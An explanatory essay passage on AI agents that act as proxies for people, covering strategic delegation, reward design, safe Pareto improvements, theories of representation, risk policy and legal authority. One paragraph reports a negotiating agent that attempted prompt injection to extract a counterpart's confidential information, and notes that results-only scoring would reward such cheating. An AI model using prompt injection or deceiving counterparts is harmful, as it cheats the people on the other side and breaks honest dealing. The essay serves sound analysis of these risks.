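They also find limits to the effect. As the number of firms grows, the best objective approaches plain profit, because each firm has less influence on the others. A monopolist has no rivals to influence, so it also wants its manager to maximise profit. Owners also distort their managers' incentives less when each firm's costs are uncertain and unrelated to the other's. By the same reasoning, a strategic objective is most useful to Ana when her agent deals with a few others and she knows their situation well.

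An owner can protect herself from a rival's bonus by ordering her agent to make exactly 4 units whatever happens. The rival's agent then can't make hers produce less, so the rival gains nothing from the bonus. But if demand changes from week to week, the owner wants an agent that adjusts to it, and such an agent will usually adjust to an aggressive rival as well.

### Secret and reversible objectives

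The first owner gained because the rival's agent responded to the bonus. If she keeps the bonus secret, the rival's agent expects her agent to make 4 units and makes 4 itself. Her agent makes 5.5, the price falls to £2.50, and she earns £13.75, less than the £16 she would have earned with a faithful agent.

The rival must also believe that the objective is fixed. Once the rival's agent has settled on 3 units, the owner would do best to drop the bonus and have her agent make 4.5 units, for a profit of £20.25. A rival who expects this won't cut its output to 3.

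Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract that outsiders can't observe can serve as a commitment. He concluded that such a contract can't change a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes, provided everyone knows that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort and that some contract would solve the ordinary problems between them.

Even when an agent's contract is secret, the other side may see that someone has hired an agent. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives an example in which one player proposes how to divide $6. He can offer the other player either $1 or $5, and if she refuses, both get nothing. If she plays for herself, she will accept $1, so he offers $1. But she can hire an agent who earns a fee only by refusing $1 or accepting $5. If the proposer sees the contract, he offers $5. If he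 sees only that she has hired an agent, he may still offer $5, reasoning that she is unlikely to have paid an agent to accept $1 when she could have accepted it herself for free.

Koçkesen and Ok acknowledge that the game also has equilibria without delegation, in which the proposer would treat an unexpected agent as a mistake and still offer $1. They find these equilibria less believable because hiring someone takes money and thought. That argument is weaker for software, because people use scheduling agents to save time and an agent may cost almost nothing. Ben therefore learns little about Ana's instructions from knowing that she has an agent.

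Ben's agent might instead learn from experience. Fershtman and Judd expect managers who compete repeatedly to discover one another's real incentives. After seeing afternoons refused a dozen times, Ben's agent could reasonably predict another refusal. But it can't learn from past refusals that Ana is unable to change the instruction. If Ben suspects that she can, his agent may hold out to see whether she does.

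### Rewards for agents with limited foresight

A proxy may need an objective different from the person's even if nobody is watching it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguish a designer's objective from the reward she gives her agent. They define the optimal reward as the one that makes a particular agent score highest on the designer's objective in the environments it will meet. In one simulation, the designer's score depends only on how often an animal is not hungry, but the animal can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The animal scores higher if it is also rewarded for relieving its thirst.

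Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) apply the idea to agents that can plan only a few steps ahead. An agent that could plan perfectly, with an accurate model of its environment, would do as well with the designer's own objective as with any other reward. A limited agent may do better with a different reward, which can partly make up for what the agent fails to foresee.

Suppose Ana's agent considers only the meeting request in front of it. The first meeting could be at ten, which Ana scores at 0.9, or at two, which she scores at 0.5. The agent chooses ten. The next request involves people who are free only at ten, so Ana loses that meeting, which would also have been worth 0.9 to her. Now suppose the agent's designer subtracts 0.5 from its reward for using ten o'clock, an hour when many colleagues are free. Ten is now worth 0.4 to the agent, less than the 0.5 for two, so it puts the first meeting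 at two. When the second request arrives, 0.4 is still better than no meeting, so it books ten. Ana's total rises from 0.9 to 1.4.

Ana doesn't dislike ten o'clock, so the penalty doesn't reflect her preferences. It also leaves her worse off whenever no second request arrives, because she then meets at two for no benefit. With these scores, the penalty is worthwhile only if the chance of a second request is above four in nine. A designer has to work out this threshold separately for each kind of agent, and a penalty that helps a short-sighted agent may hurt a replacement that plans better.

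This argument doesn't depend on other agents' responses, so Ana can keep the penalty secret without losing any of its benefit. But a reward can both help an agent learn and change what its partners learn.

### Prosocial agents in stag hunts

In a Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Both do best if they hunt the stag together. But a selfish hunter should hunt the stag only if the other is more than 75% likely to hunt it too. Two cautious learners can therefore easily settle for hares.

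A hunter who values the other's payoff as much as her own takes more risk than a selfish one. If the other hunts the stag with probability q, the pair's expected total is 3 + 5q if she hunts the stag and 6 − 3q if she hunts a hare, so she prefers the stag whenever q is above 37.5%. If she hunts the stag more than three-quarters of the time, a selfish partner does best to hunt it too, and each gets 4 when both do.

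Peysakhovich and Lerer (2018), in *Prosocial Learning Agents Solve Generalized Stag Hunts Better than Selfish Ones*, asked how to design a single agent when the other agents are ordinary selfish learners. They found that including its partners' rewards in that agent's objective made the group more likely to settle on the better outcome, which raised the agent's own long-run payoff. The result also held in more complex games that the agents had to learn from images.

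The single generous car described earlier always left its own passenger worse off, because its selfish counterpart could take the autobahn and keep the benefit. In a Stag Hunt, a selfish partner has no reason to exploit a generous one, since a hare is worth less to him than his share of the stag. A generous proxy can therefore benefit a selfish person, but only in some games. Even then it may fail, because if both hunters start by choosing the stag half the time, the generous one moves towards the stag and the selfish one towards hares, and the result depends on who changes faster.

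### Households that share a power supply

In many situations, people gain by coordinating, but each is tempted to leave the necessary sacrifices to others. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) studies software agents that decide when to run household appliances. Electricity gets more expensive when many households use it at once, so every household would like the others to wait.

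In their simplest example, two households each run one appliance for ten hours and want to start at the same time. Electricity costs $5 per kilowatt-hour when one appliance is running, and $10 when both are. Each hour of delay costs a household $30 in inconvenience.

| Schedule | Household 1 | Household 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both start at the preferred time | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Household 2 waits one hour | not given | $505 | not given |
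| Household 2 waits ten hours | $250 | $550 | $800 |

For each hour a household waits, it saves $25 on electricity but loses $30 in inconvenience, so neither wants to wait and both pay $500. If they took turns waiting ten hours, each household's electricity and inconvenience would total $550 one day and $250 the next, an average of $400.

Perera and colleagues simplify this to a repeated game. The extra cost of running both appliances together is 1, and the inconvenience of waiting is 1 + p, where p is between 0 and 1 (0.2 in the example). The chance that the game continues for another day is δ. The household that waits first bears 1 + p on the first day, the third, the fifth and so on. This is better for it than bearing the extra cost of 1 every day only if p is less than δ. If the households know which day will be the last, turn-taking fails, because nobody would wait on that day, so nobody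 has a reason to wait on the day before it, and so on back to the first day.

Agents may not learn to take turns even when turn-taking is an equilibrium. In the paper's simulation, two populations gradually switched to more successful strategies. It was run 1,000 times from random starting points, with p at 0.5. When δ was 0.51, most runs ended with everyone starting at the preferred time. More runs reached turn-taking when δ was 0.95, but few people expect to deal with one another for as long as that value implies.

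They therefore add an intrinsic reward. An agent gets a bonus for a period if it meets three conditions:

- It gave up some of its own advantage in a way that lowered prices for others.
- Its own cost was below its average.
- The population's cost was below its average.

The bonus is:

bonus = Ω × cost of cooperation ÷ household's total cost

Here Ω is a large constant, and the cost of cooperation is how much more the household paid than it would have with its best reply to everyone else's schedule. If two households take turns over two days, each pays $800 in total and gives up $50 on the day it waits. With the Ω of 1,500 that the researchers used for two households with one appliance each, the bonus is 93.75. When the bonus applies, it has a weight of 0.99 in the training signal, and the agent saves its household money even though the household's actual cost has a weight of only 0.01.

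An agent can calculate all this from total demand and prices, which are public. It doesn't need to know who the other households are, what appliances they have or how much they dislike waiting. The conditions also partly protect the agent from exploitation, since it gets no bonus for sacrifices that leave its own household worse off than usual.

With the bonus, the simulated populations reached turn-taking even when δ was 0.51. At p = 0.5 this can cut costs by about 25%. Agents trained by reinforcement learning also learned to alternate. When each of two households had two appliances, the agents found the better of two equilibria more often than without the bonus.

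Perera and colleagues then gave the bonus to only one of the two populations. Both still had lower costs than when neither had it, so they conclude that adopters are not penalised and that people could start using such agents one at a time. But when δ was low, the households without the bonus gained more, because the adopters were more likely to take the first inconvenient turn. Under the payoff formulas, with p = 0.5 and δ = 0.51, a household that goes first reduces its congestion and inconvenience costs by less than 1%, while the other reduces its costs by about 49%. At δ = 0.95, the reductions are about 23% and 27%. An adopter that meets a household that never waits loses little if it copies the other's last move, because it makes one wasted sacrifice and then returns to its preferred time.

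All of these results come from simulations. The larger simulations used Australian data on electricity use and prices but did not include the bonus. Selfish agents did badly in them, and with six households their highest cost was more than double that of the best central plan. The researchers report tests of the bonus only with two households or two populations. In a street of fifty households, it would be much harder to tell from total demand whether anyone had returned a favour.

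### Instructions that leave nobody worse off

The sales bonus helped one owner at the other's expense, and then hurt both. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) looks for instructions that leave no principal worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the agents' instructions that guarantees every principal a result at least as good as they would get by telling the agents to do their best in the original game. The guarantee must not depend on estimates of how likely the agents are to make particular choices.

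In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it. Each representative also decides whether to raise an army. A country with an army gets 5 against a country without one, which gets −5, so both representatives will raise armies. The payoffs then depend on the demands:

| Demands | Both have armies | Neither has an army |
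|---|---|---|
| Both countries demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only country 1 demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only country 2 demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The countries can tell their representatives not to raise armies, but to treat a clash of demands as if it were still worth −3. The representatives then face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. If they clash, however, each country gets 1 instead of −3, and all other payoffs are unchanged. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an equilibrium in which each representative makes a demand a quarter of the time. In that equilibrium, the instructions would raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1, but they are safe whatever the odds are.

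The false value is essential because if the representatives knew that a clash was worth 1, both would always demand the desert and each country would get 1. That would be worse for a country that would otherwise have won the desert outright and received 2.

The argument assumes that the representatives never choose an option when another is better whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country's instruction must also be public and binding, and must apply only if the other country gives the matching instruction. Otherwise, one country could raise an army and take the desert.

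Sometimes one principal can make the change alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that choose between projects and share a resource. Robot 1 has an incentive to steal the resource, so robot 2 guards it closely, which slows both down. Robot 1's owner can publicly forbid it from stealing and adjust its objective so that the choice between projects stays the same. Robot 2 then has no reason to guard the resource, and both owners do better.

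A related method leaves the agents' strategies alone and changes what happens when they fail to agree. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* calls this renegotiation. If the programs would have reached an outcome that is bad for everyone, they replace it with one that is better for everyone. Ana and Ben could use this if both have stubborn agents. The agents would bargain as if a deadlock meant no meeting, but if they deadlocked, Ana and Ben would meet at two o'clock and get 0.5 each.

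However, Ana might respond by making her agent more stubborn, since a deadlock would no longer mean losing the meeting. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. If Ben expects this, he may refuse the agreement even though it would have benefited both of them had their agents stayed the same. One remedy is for Ben to join only if Ana's agent makes the same demands it would have made if he had refused, but he then has to verify what her agent would have done in a situation that never arose.

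The Center also describes surrogate goals, which are meant to reduce the harm from threats. Suppose sellers sometimes threaten to give Ana a bad rating unless her agent pays more. The agent's designer could make it care slightly more about the rating of a spare account that Ana never uses. A seller who knows this would threaten the spare account instead. The agent would give in as often as before, but Ana would lose nothing if the seller carried out the threat.

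People may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Ana and Ben would both gain if a deadlock led to a meeting at ten, two or four, but Ana prefers ten and Ben prefers four, so choosing among these times repeats their original dispute. If they can't agree, they are no worse off than before.

Recent work makes these agreements available in more games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, have the players choose moves on paper, after binding themselves to turn the result into real moves and payments. Their example is a version of Chicken, in which two players each dare or swerve:

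| Moves on paper | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff moves halfway towards 5. This preserves the structure of the game, so the players should choose as they would have in the original. In the real game, player 2 can also "concede", which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. She would never choose this by herself, but it produces the largest total. If player 1 dares on paper and player 2 swerves, player 2 concedes in the real game and player 1 transfers 3 to her, leaving them with 5 and 3.

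Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of agreement on random two-player games, using 50,000 games of each size from three to nine moves per player. Allowing payments made safe improvements considerably more common and larger. Payments also tended to make it harder to choose among the improvements, since any extra payment to one player comes from the other. Random games don't particularly resemble the situations proxies meet, so the tests compare the kinds of agreement but don't show how often people could use them.

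### Whether such a proxy misstates the person

A critic can object that these proxies give other people a false picture of their principals. Ben sees an agent that ranks no meeting above a meeting at two. If he thinks Ana ranks them the same way, he is wrong about her and may like her less. A mediator that combines several proxies' objectives would also count a preference nobody has. Even the harmless penalty on ten o'clock could lead a colleague who looked at Ana's bookings to conclude wrongly that she disliked mornings.

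The reply is that strategic delegation works through disclosure. The sales bonus raised the owner's profit only when the rival's agent knew about it, and Fershtman and Judd observe that every owner in their model wants her manager's incentives to be common knowledge. The rival knows that the owner wants profit and that her agent has a different objective. Safe Pareto improvements are also public, and each side accepts them because it knows that the agents' payoffs differ from the principals'. Ana's agent can likewise tell Ben's agent truthfully that it can't accept anything after noon, instead of falsely saying that Ana is busy.

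This answers the objection only when the objective is real and the other side can check it. Ana would do even better if Ben's agent wrongly believed that hers was stubborn, because hers could then give way if he turned out to have no free mornings. The owner in the duopoly faces the same temptation, since she earns £18 with a genuine bonus but £20.25 if the rival believes in one that she has secretly removed. In some schemes disclosure can come afterwards, and *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that people can verify only after the event. Without verification, Ben's agent has good reason to ignore what Ana's agent says about its instructions. Ben may also have a claim to honest dealing, regardless of what serves Ana, which raises the question of what duties a proxy has to its counterparties.

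## The view that a representative must be authorised and answerable

Suppose a start-up copies Ana's old emails without asking her, trains a model on them and lets it answer her invitations. The model accepts what she would accept, shares her preferences and gets her ten o'clock more often than she would herself. Ben would be right to ignore it because Ana never gave it the power to commit her, even though it is an excellent proxy judged by its behaviour, goals or results.

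Supporters of this view conclude that being like someone or sharing their ends doesn't make you their representative. Ana's twin sister can't sign a lease for her just because they are alike, but a solicitor who barely knows Ana can if she appoints him. His signature commits her because she authorised him, and she keeps some control because he has to answer to her for what he does.

### Pitkin's four senses of representation

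Political theorists have long asked the same question about members of parliament. Much of their debate starts from Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, who examined the different ways people use the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sorts her results into four views:

| View | What matters | How to judge the representative |
|---|---|---|
| Formalistic | How she got the position, and whether people can sanction her or make her respond | No standard for how well she acts |
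| Descriptive | Whether she resembles the people she represents | Accuracy of the resemblance |
| Symbolic | What she means to the people she stands for | How far they accept her |
| Substantive | What she does on their behalf | Whether the results serve their interests |

The formalistic view covers both authorisation and accountability. A clone of Ana is an unusual case of descriptive representation, because it resembles one person in conduct rather than a constituency in background. An agent that pursues her preferences is closer to substantive representation. Pitkin thought some disputes about representatives arise because people apply one view's standard to another. The start-up's model is such a case, because its maker could answer the complaint that it had no authority by citing its accuracy.

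The political theorist Jane Mansbridge separates two meanings of accountability. It can mean that a representative has to explain what she did, or that she faces a penalty for doing it badly. People need to watch their representative and threaten penalties if they expect her interests to conflict with theirs, but they can rely more on explanations if they can choose someone who already wants what they want. Mansbridge thinks real arrangements always mix the two.

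When the representative is software, accountability depends more on choosing it well and getting explanations from it. Ana can't fine her agent or threaten its career. She can switch it off or buy another, but that penalises the company that sold it. An explanation may be a log of what the agent did, or a conversation in which Ana and the agent question each other and check whether they still agree. A conversation also lets Ana correct what the agent believes about her, but it works only if the agent's stated reasons are the ones that led to its choices, which is hard to check with a language model.

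Some theorists deny that a representative needs authorisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Wendy Salkin's account of informal representatives, people whom an audience treats as speaking for a group although nobody elected or chose them. Some of them don't know they have this role, and others don't want it. Software could acquire this role too. If Ben's agent writes to a chatbot on Ana's website and treats the reply as her acceptance, the chatbot affects her diary without her permission. Salkin distinguishes this kind of influence from authorisation, which requires someone to grant power consciously. Her account explains how an unauthorised agent can gain influence, but it gives Ben no reason to think Ana has agreed to anything.

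### Instructions and judgement

Once Ana has authorised an agent, she has to decide how much freedom to give it. Political theorists distinguish delegates, who follow the expressed wishes of the people they represent, from trustees, who follow their own judgement. (Hua and colleagues use "delegate" more broadly, for any agent with authority to act.) Edmund Burke, the classic defender of trustees, told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative who gave up his judgement to their opinion would betray them. Pitkin explains that for Burke an interest has "an objective, impersonal, unattached reality", so a representative could understand the voters' interest better than they did.

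Suppose Ana has told her agent "mornings only", and Ben's agent will agree only to Thursday at 2 p.m. Ana's agent would decline if it were acting as a delegate, but as a trustee it would accept if it had information that the project would stall without a meeting.

Pitkin thought both sides of this dispute were partly right. A representative who never acts independently is only a messenger, but if he keeps overriding people's wishes, they are no longer acting through him. She argued that he should serve their interest while being responsive to their wishes, without needing an instruction for every step. By this standard, Ana's agent may accept two o'clock if it has good reason to think she won't object. If it expects an objection, it needs a good explanation and should normally ask first.

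Andrew Rehfeld, another political theorist, argues that the delegate–trustee distinction runs together three separate questions:

- Does the representative aim at the good of everyone or only of some people?
- Does he rely on his own judgement or someone else's?
- How responsive is he to sanctions?

A designer can decide separately whose good an agent aims at, whose judgement it uses, and whether the person it represents can stop it. Ana's agent might aim only at her good, use its own judgement about which slots serve it, and stop as soon as she tells it to. Burke's trustee also used his own judgement, but for the good of the whole nation rather than of Bristol. A calendar agent modelled on him would pick whatever suited the whole office, and Ana might reasonably object that she hadn't appointed it to do that.

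Companies that make agents already have to choose between instructions and judgement. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its language model Claude to behave, generally favours good judgement over strict rules because rules can't cover every situation. It favours rules where errors would be severe, where judgement may be unreliable, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. The last condition often applies in negotiation, because a counterpart that can talk an agent into exceptions will keep asking for them. It would therefore make sense to make Ana's spending limit a rule and let the agent use its judgement to choose between two good slots.

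A limit on authority also changes when an agent should ask its user a question. Baarslag and colleagues proposed that an agent ask when the answer is worth more than the bother to the user. But an agent with limited authority must ask before exceeding it, even if it is almost sure of the answer. Suppose Ana has authorised £300 for a chair that is worth £400 to her, and the seller wants £305 immediately. An agent that maximises her expected benefit would buy the chair, while one that keeps to its authority would message her first and might lose a purchase that would have left her £95 better off. She accepts such losses because the limit also protects her when the agent is confident but wrong.

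No fixed limit covers every case in which an agent should ask its user. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* lists getting agents to pursue what users really want as one of the harder unsolved problems in building them, and says this depends on an agent knowing when to stop and ask. Agents also increasingly pass parts of a task to other agents, which makes it harder for a user to follow and steer the work. If Ana's agent hires a booking agent, she may not know that the booking agent exists, let alone have authorised it.

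### Whose proxy is it?

Ana gives her agent instructions, but a company designed it and a regulator may limit what it can do. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) asks whom such an agent should act for, and calls this the "moral proxy problem". One answer is the low-level agent, meaning the user or whoever would have made the decision without the machine. The other is a high-level agent, such as a designer, distributor or regulator, who can control the behaviour of many machines at once.

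Much of the writing on machine ethics assumes the low-level answer. Thoma (2021), in *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf*, gives the example of the Moral Machine, a website where people around the world judged what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable crash. Participants judged one car at a time, as if the only change were that a machine had replaced the driver. Other writers want users to choose their car's ethical settings because they think imposing them would be paternalistic. Thoma replies that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was that person's to make, which is the point in dispute.

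The two answers sometimes lead to the same design. Drivers who would each choose a selfish setting may still all welcome a compulsory altruistic one, as with the weight imposed on every car. Thoma shows that users and designers can disagree even when one machine's choices have no effect on another's, as long as the choices involve risk.

### One bet or a hundred

Samuelson (1963), in *Risk and Uncertainty*, describes a scholar who turned down a single even-odds bet to win $200 or lose $100. The scholar said he would feel the loss more than the gain, but would gladly take a hundred such bets.

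The single bet is worth $50 on average and loses money half the time. A hundred bets are worth $5,000 on average. They lose money overall only if he wins 33 or fewer, and the chance of that is about one in 2,300.

Samuelson calls this reasoning "A Fallacy of Large Numbers" in his subtitle. He remarks that if losing $100 hurts, losing $10,000 must hurt too, and a hundred bets make that loss possible. The reasoning also has a consistency problem if the scholar would refuse one more bet however much he had already won or lost. Adding a hundredth bet to ninety-nine would then make the series worse for him, as would adding the ninety-ninth to ninety-eight, and so on down to the first. By the usual theory of rational choice, he should therefore refuse the whole series.

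In the moral proxy problem, nobody has to hold both attitudes, because one person faces the single choice and another faces the hundred. Thoma imagines an automated rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents:

| | Accident 1 | Accident 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One choice | 1 person saved for certain | 50% chance of saving 3, otherwise nobody |
| The same choice made 100 times | 100 saved for certain | 150 saved on average |

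Thoma thinks that a human coordinator who faces this choice once could reasonably send the team to Accident 1 to be sure of saving somebody. But a designer who settles a hundred such choices at once would be almost certain to save more people by always sending the team to Accident 2. The chance of saving fewer than a hundred people is 0.04%, the same as in the scholar's bets, because it would again take 33 or fewer successes.

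How many choices a designer needs to control depends on how good the risk is. Thoma finds the case for caution even clearer if Accident 2 offers only a 34% chance of saving three people, an average of 1.02 people saved. Over a hundred repetitions, the risky policy would do worse than the safe one nearly half the time. A designer would need more than 50,000 independent choices to be as confident as before.

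The same conflict can arise over money. Suppose Ana is selling her bicycle, and accepting the current offer would leave her £100 better off. If her agent holds out, there is a 50% chance that she gains £300 and a 50% chance that the buyer leaves and she gains nothing. Ana has only one bicycle to sell and would rather have the £100. The company that makes the agent has 10,000 users in her position. If all their agents hold out, the users gain about £1.5 million in total, compared with £1 million if they all accept.

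A designer can build some of Ana's caution into her utility function. If each extra pound matters less to her than the one before, the first £100 may be worth more than half as much to her as £300, and an agent that maximises her expected utility will accept the offer. But this doesn't explain every cautious choice. In the rescue example, the third life is worth as much as the first, and someone may still prefer the certain rescue. Thoma calls this pure risk aversion. The standard way to design an agent is to specify how valuable each outcome is and have the agent maximise the average, which rules out pure risk aversion.

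A proxy for the user would need a separate setting for risk. If the designer can't find out how cautious the user is, one proposal is to assume the most cautious reasonable attitude.

### The cost of each answer

Thoma also gives an example in which caution leads to more deaths. A self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that it kills that person. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance that another car hits it and the two people in that other car die. Thoma expects that many drivers would stay in their lane, even after reflection, to rule out two deaths. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200.

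A regulator who lets owners set their own level of caution may therefore accept about a hundred more deaths. But if every car changes lanes, some owners will have to live with a crash that resulted from a choice they would not have made. Thoma doesn't think either answer is obviously right, and expects the best one to vary with context.

This makes it harder to say who should answer for the harm. Many writers want designers and users to share responsibility. But it seems unfair to blame the owner of the one car that crashed if the choice makes sense only as a policy for 100,000 cases. It also seems unfair to blame the designer for the hundred extra deaths if she gave owners the caution they wanted. Luck adds to the problem, since two people may use identical cars in the same way and only one of them meets a stumbling pedestrian.

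The high-level answer is weaker than it looks when an agent represents one person in a negotiation. Samuelson's scholar would collect the results of all hundred bets, but Ana gets only the result of her own. If every agent holds out, about half the sellers get nothing, however high the average is. Without pooling, the company risks the sale of Ana's bicycle to improve its average. If it pooled the gains and paid every seller £140, Ana could accept the policy for her own sake.

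The argument also depends on the cases being independent, as Thoma says, but copies of one model can share a mistake. Suppose the company thinks holding out works half the time, but it works only 30% of the time. Holding out is then worth £90 on average, less than the £100 on offer. Over 10,000 sales, a company that expected a near-certain gain from holding out would almost certainly earn less than if it had accepted every offer.

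Ana may, however, already take the designer's view of choices she makes often. Thoma notes that a user who faces the same risk many times also has reason to go by the average. Ana arranges hundreds of meetings a year, so her agent can gamble on a better slot without much danger to her. The two answers conflict mainly over choices that are rare and important for the user but routine for the company, such as decisions about a salary or the sale of a house.

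### The people on the other side

An agent may also affect people who are neither its user nor its designer. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system has direct alignment if its goals are consistent with those of its operator, whatever happens to other people. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. They define the operator as whoever creates, runs and controls the system, and note that these may be different parties. Often a company creates the proxy and a user such as Ana instructs it, so even direct alignment raises the question of whom the proxy should be aligned with.

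They illustrate the distinction with two imaginary developers. Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and leaves out their race to avoid bias. The program picks up the same bias from names, addresses and schools. This is a failure of direct alignment, because Ted didn't want that result. Mark builds a system that recommends posts to get people to spend more time on a social network. He finds that it is making them more politically polarised but carries on. His system does what he wants, so the failure is one of social alignment. Better engineering could help Ted, but Mark has no reason to change anything unless laws, social norms or market pressure give him one.

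Ana's agent could fail in either way. Suppose it provisionally books every free hour Ben and Cleo have so that she can choose at the last minute. If Ana would be embarrassed to learn of this, the agent has failed her. If she is delighted, it has represented her faithfully and with her authority, but Ben and Cleo still can't arrange anything else. Ana's permission doesn't settle whether the bookings are acceptable, because she can't give up Ben's claims for him.

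Korinek and Balwit describe an ideal form of social alignment based on a measure of everyone's welfare, but they consider it unattainable in practice and settle for the more limited social preferences that can be determined. In a negotiation, this suggests a few minimum duties to the other side, such as not lying, rather than a duty to get Ben a good deal. These duties matter more if people will let an agent tell lies that they themselves wouldn't tell.

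Lawyers already have to balance a client's interests against fair dealing. In October 2026, the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about this. According to the summary in Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, two people with knowledge of the talks said the company wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while still seeking a reasonable outcome. Agents could negotiate anything from the price of a second-hand item to a salary. Anthropic was also considering how often an agent should check with its user, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming paranoid.

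Anthropic declined to comment, so these details rest on unnamed sources, but they fit what the company has published. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* quotes an April research post in which Anthropic wrote that legal and policy frameworks for AI models that make deals for people "simply don't exist yet".

Realtid also reports that Anthropic's researchers compared AI agents with human ones. An American stockbroker has to seek the best available price for a client, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. The researchers suggested that AI agents might need similar certification, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. These measures protect the client but wouldn't necessarily protect anyone else, because an agent can get its client the best price by cheating the seller.

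Michelle Vaccaro, a professor at Harvard Business School, ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. In one, NDTV Profit reports, an agent tried to extract confidential information from its counterpart by prompt injection, which means putting instructions in a message to get the other model to follow them. If Ana's agent did this to learn the lowest price a seller would take, she would get a better deal, and an evaluator who looked only at her results would give the agent a higher score for cheating.

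### Authority in law

Anthropic has reportedly explored the idea of a signed document that confirms an agent's task and the rules it must follow. Realtid compares this to a power of attorney. Ben's agent could check such a document before negotiating, which would expose the start-up's unauthorised copy of Ana.

A signed instruction would also be good evidence that Ana's refusal to meet after noon is real, although she could sign a different instruction tomorrow. When her agent is buying something, she would have to leave her reservation price out of it.

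The law on human agents provides a model for limiting what proxy agents may do. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place, mais qui fixe les règles*, points to the French law of mandate, under which one person authorises another to act for her and the agent may not exceed that authority. A human agent who exceeds it can be made to pay for the damage, but a program has no money of its own, so the user, the company or the other party to the deal has to bear the loss.

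Thoma mentions that German law holds individual users liable for damage caused by parking distance sensors, and that legal scholars have discussed an "electronic person", a legal body made up of designers, producers, users and others that would bear responsibility collectively. The parking rule seems fair because the driver is in the car and can brake. The same rule would be harsher on someone whose agent bought the wrong car while she was asleep and unable to stop it.

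### An answerable agent can still be a poor one

Suppose Ana's agent never exceeds the mandate she signed, asks her whenever it has to, keeps a complete log, and books four o'clock every time. It is properly authorised and fully answerable, but it represents her badly. The formalistic view provides no standard for how well a representative acts, so when Ana reads the log, she has to judge the agent by some other standard, such as what she would have done, what she prefers, or how well another agent would have served her.

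Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) shows that people can authorise an agent that has only a limited understanding of their preferences. Employees chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, then voluntarily sent an agent to trade books for them. They also ranked ten books, and the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It found that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the participants, and a signed mandate wouldn't have supplied it.

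Accountability also depends on Ana noticing that something has gone wrong. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, people with a weaker agent got worse deals but didn't seem to notice, according to Mint's *Anthropic secretly created a Claude-powered marketplace where AI agents bought and sold*. A log of an agent's actions won't necessarily reveal the better deal that it missed. Even if Ana does notice, she may still have to honour the bad deal, since her authority made it binding. An unfaithful agent can therefore do her more harm if it has authority, because Ben could ignore an agent without it.

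A supporter of this view can accept all of this and still insist that a faithful agent needs permission. Ana can then give an agent more or less power depending on how well it understands her. She might let a new agent only suggest meeting times at first, allow it to book routine meetings once its suggestions are good, and keep negotiating her salary herself.

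## Whether a reward function can hold a person's preferences

However much authority Ana gives her agent, somebody still has to tell it what she wants. The examples so far have represented her preferences as a score for each time slot, which a designer can use as a reward. Some researchers think that a reward can express any coherent preference and that the hard part is finding the right reward. Others doubt that people have settled preferences for a reward to express.

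### Five conditions

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out when this is true for a person's preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories. They prove that a reward can express these preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

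| Condition | What it requires | How Ana might break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two outcomes, she prefers one or likes them equally | She can't rank a job near her parents against a better one abroad, and doesn't think they are equally good |
| Transitivity | If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C | She will always pay £50 more for a slightly better laptop, so she prefers the £600 model to the £550 one and that to the £500 one, but £100 more seems too much, so she prefers the £500 model to the £600 one |
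| Independence | Her choice between A and B stays the same if each comes with the same chance of getting C instead | She wants the cheapest transport with at most a 10% chance of being late |
| Continuity | If she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | She would like a discount, but not at any risk, however small, of her medical records leaking |
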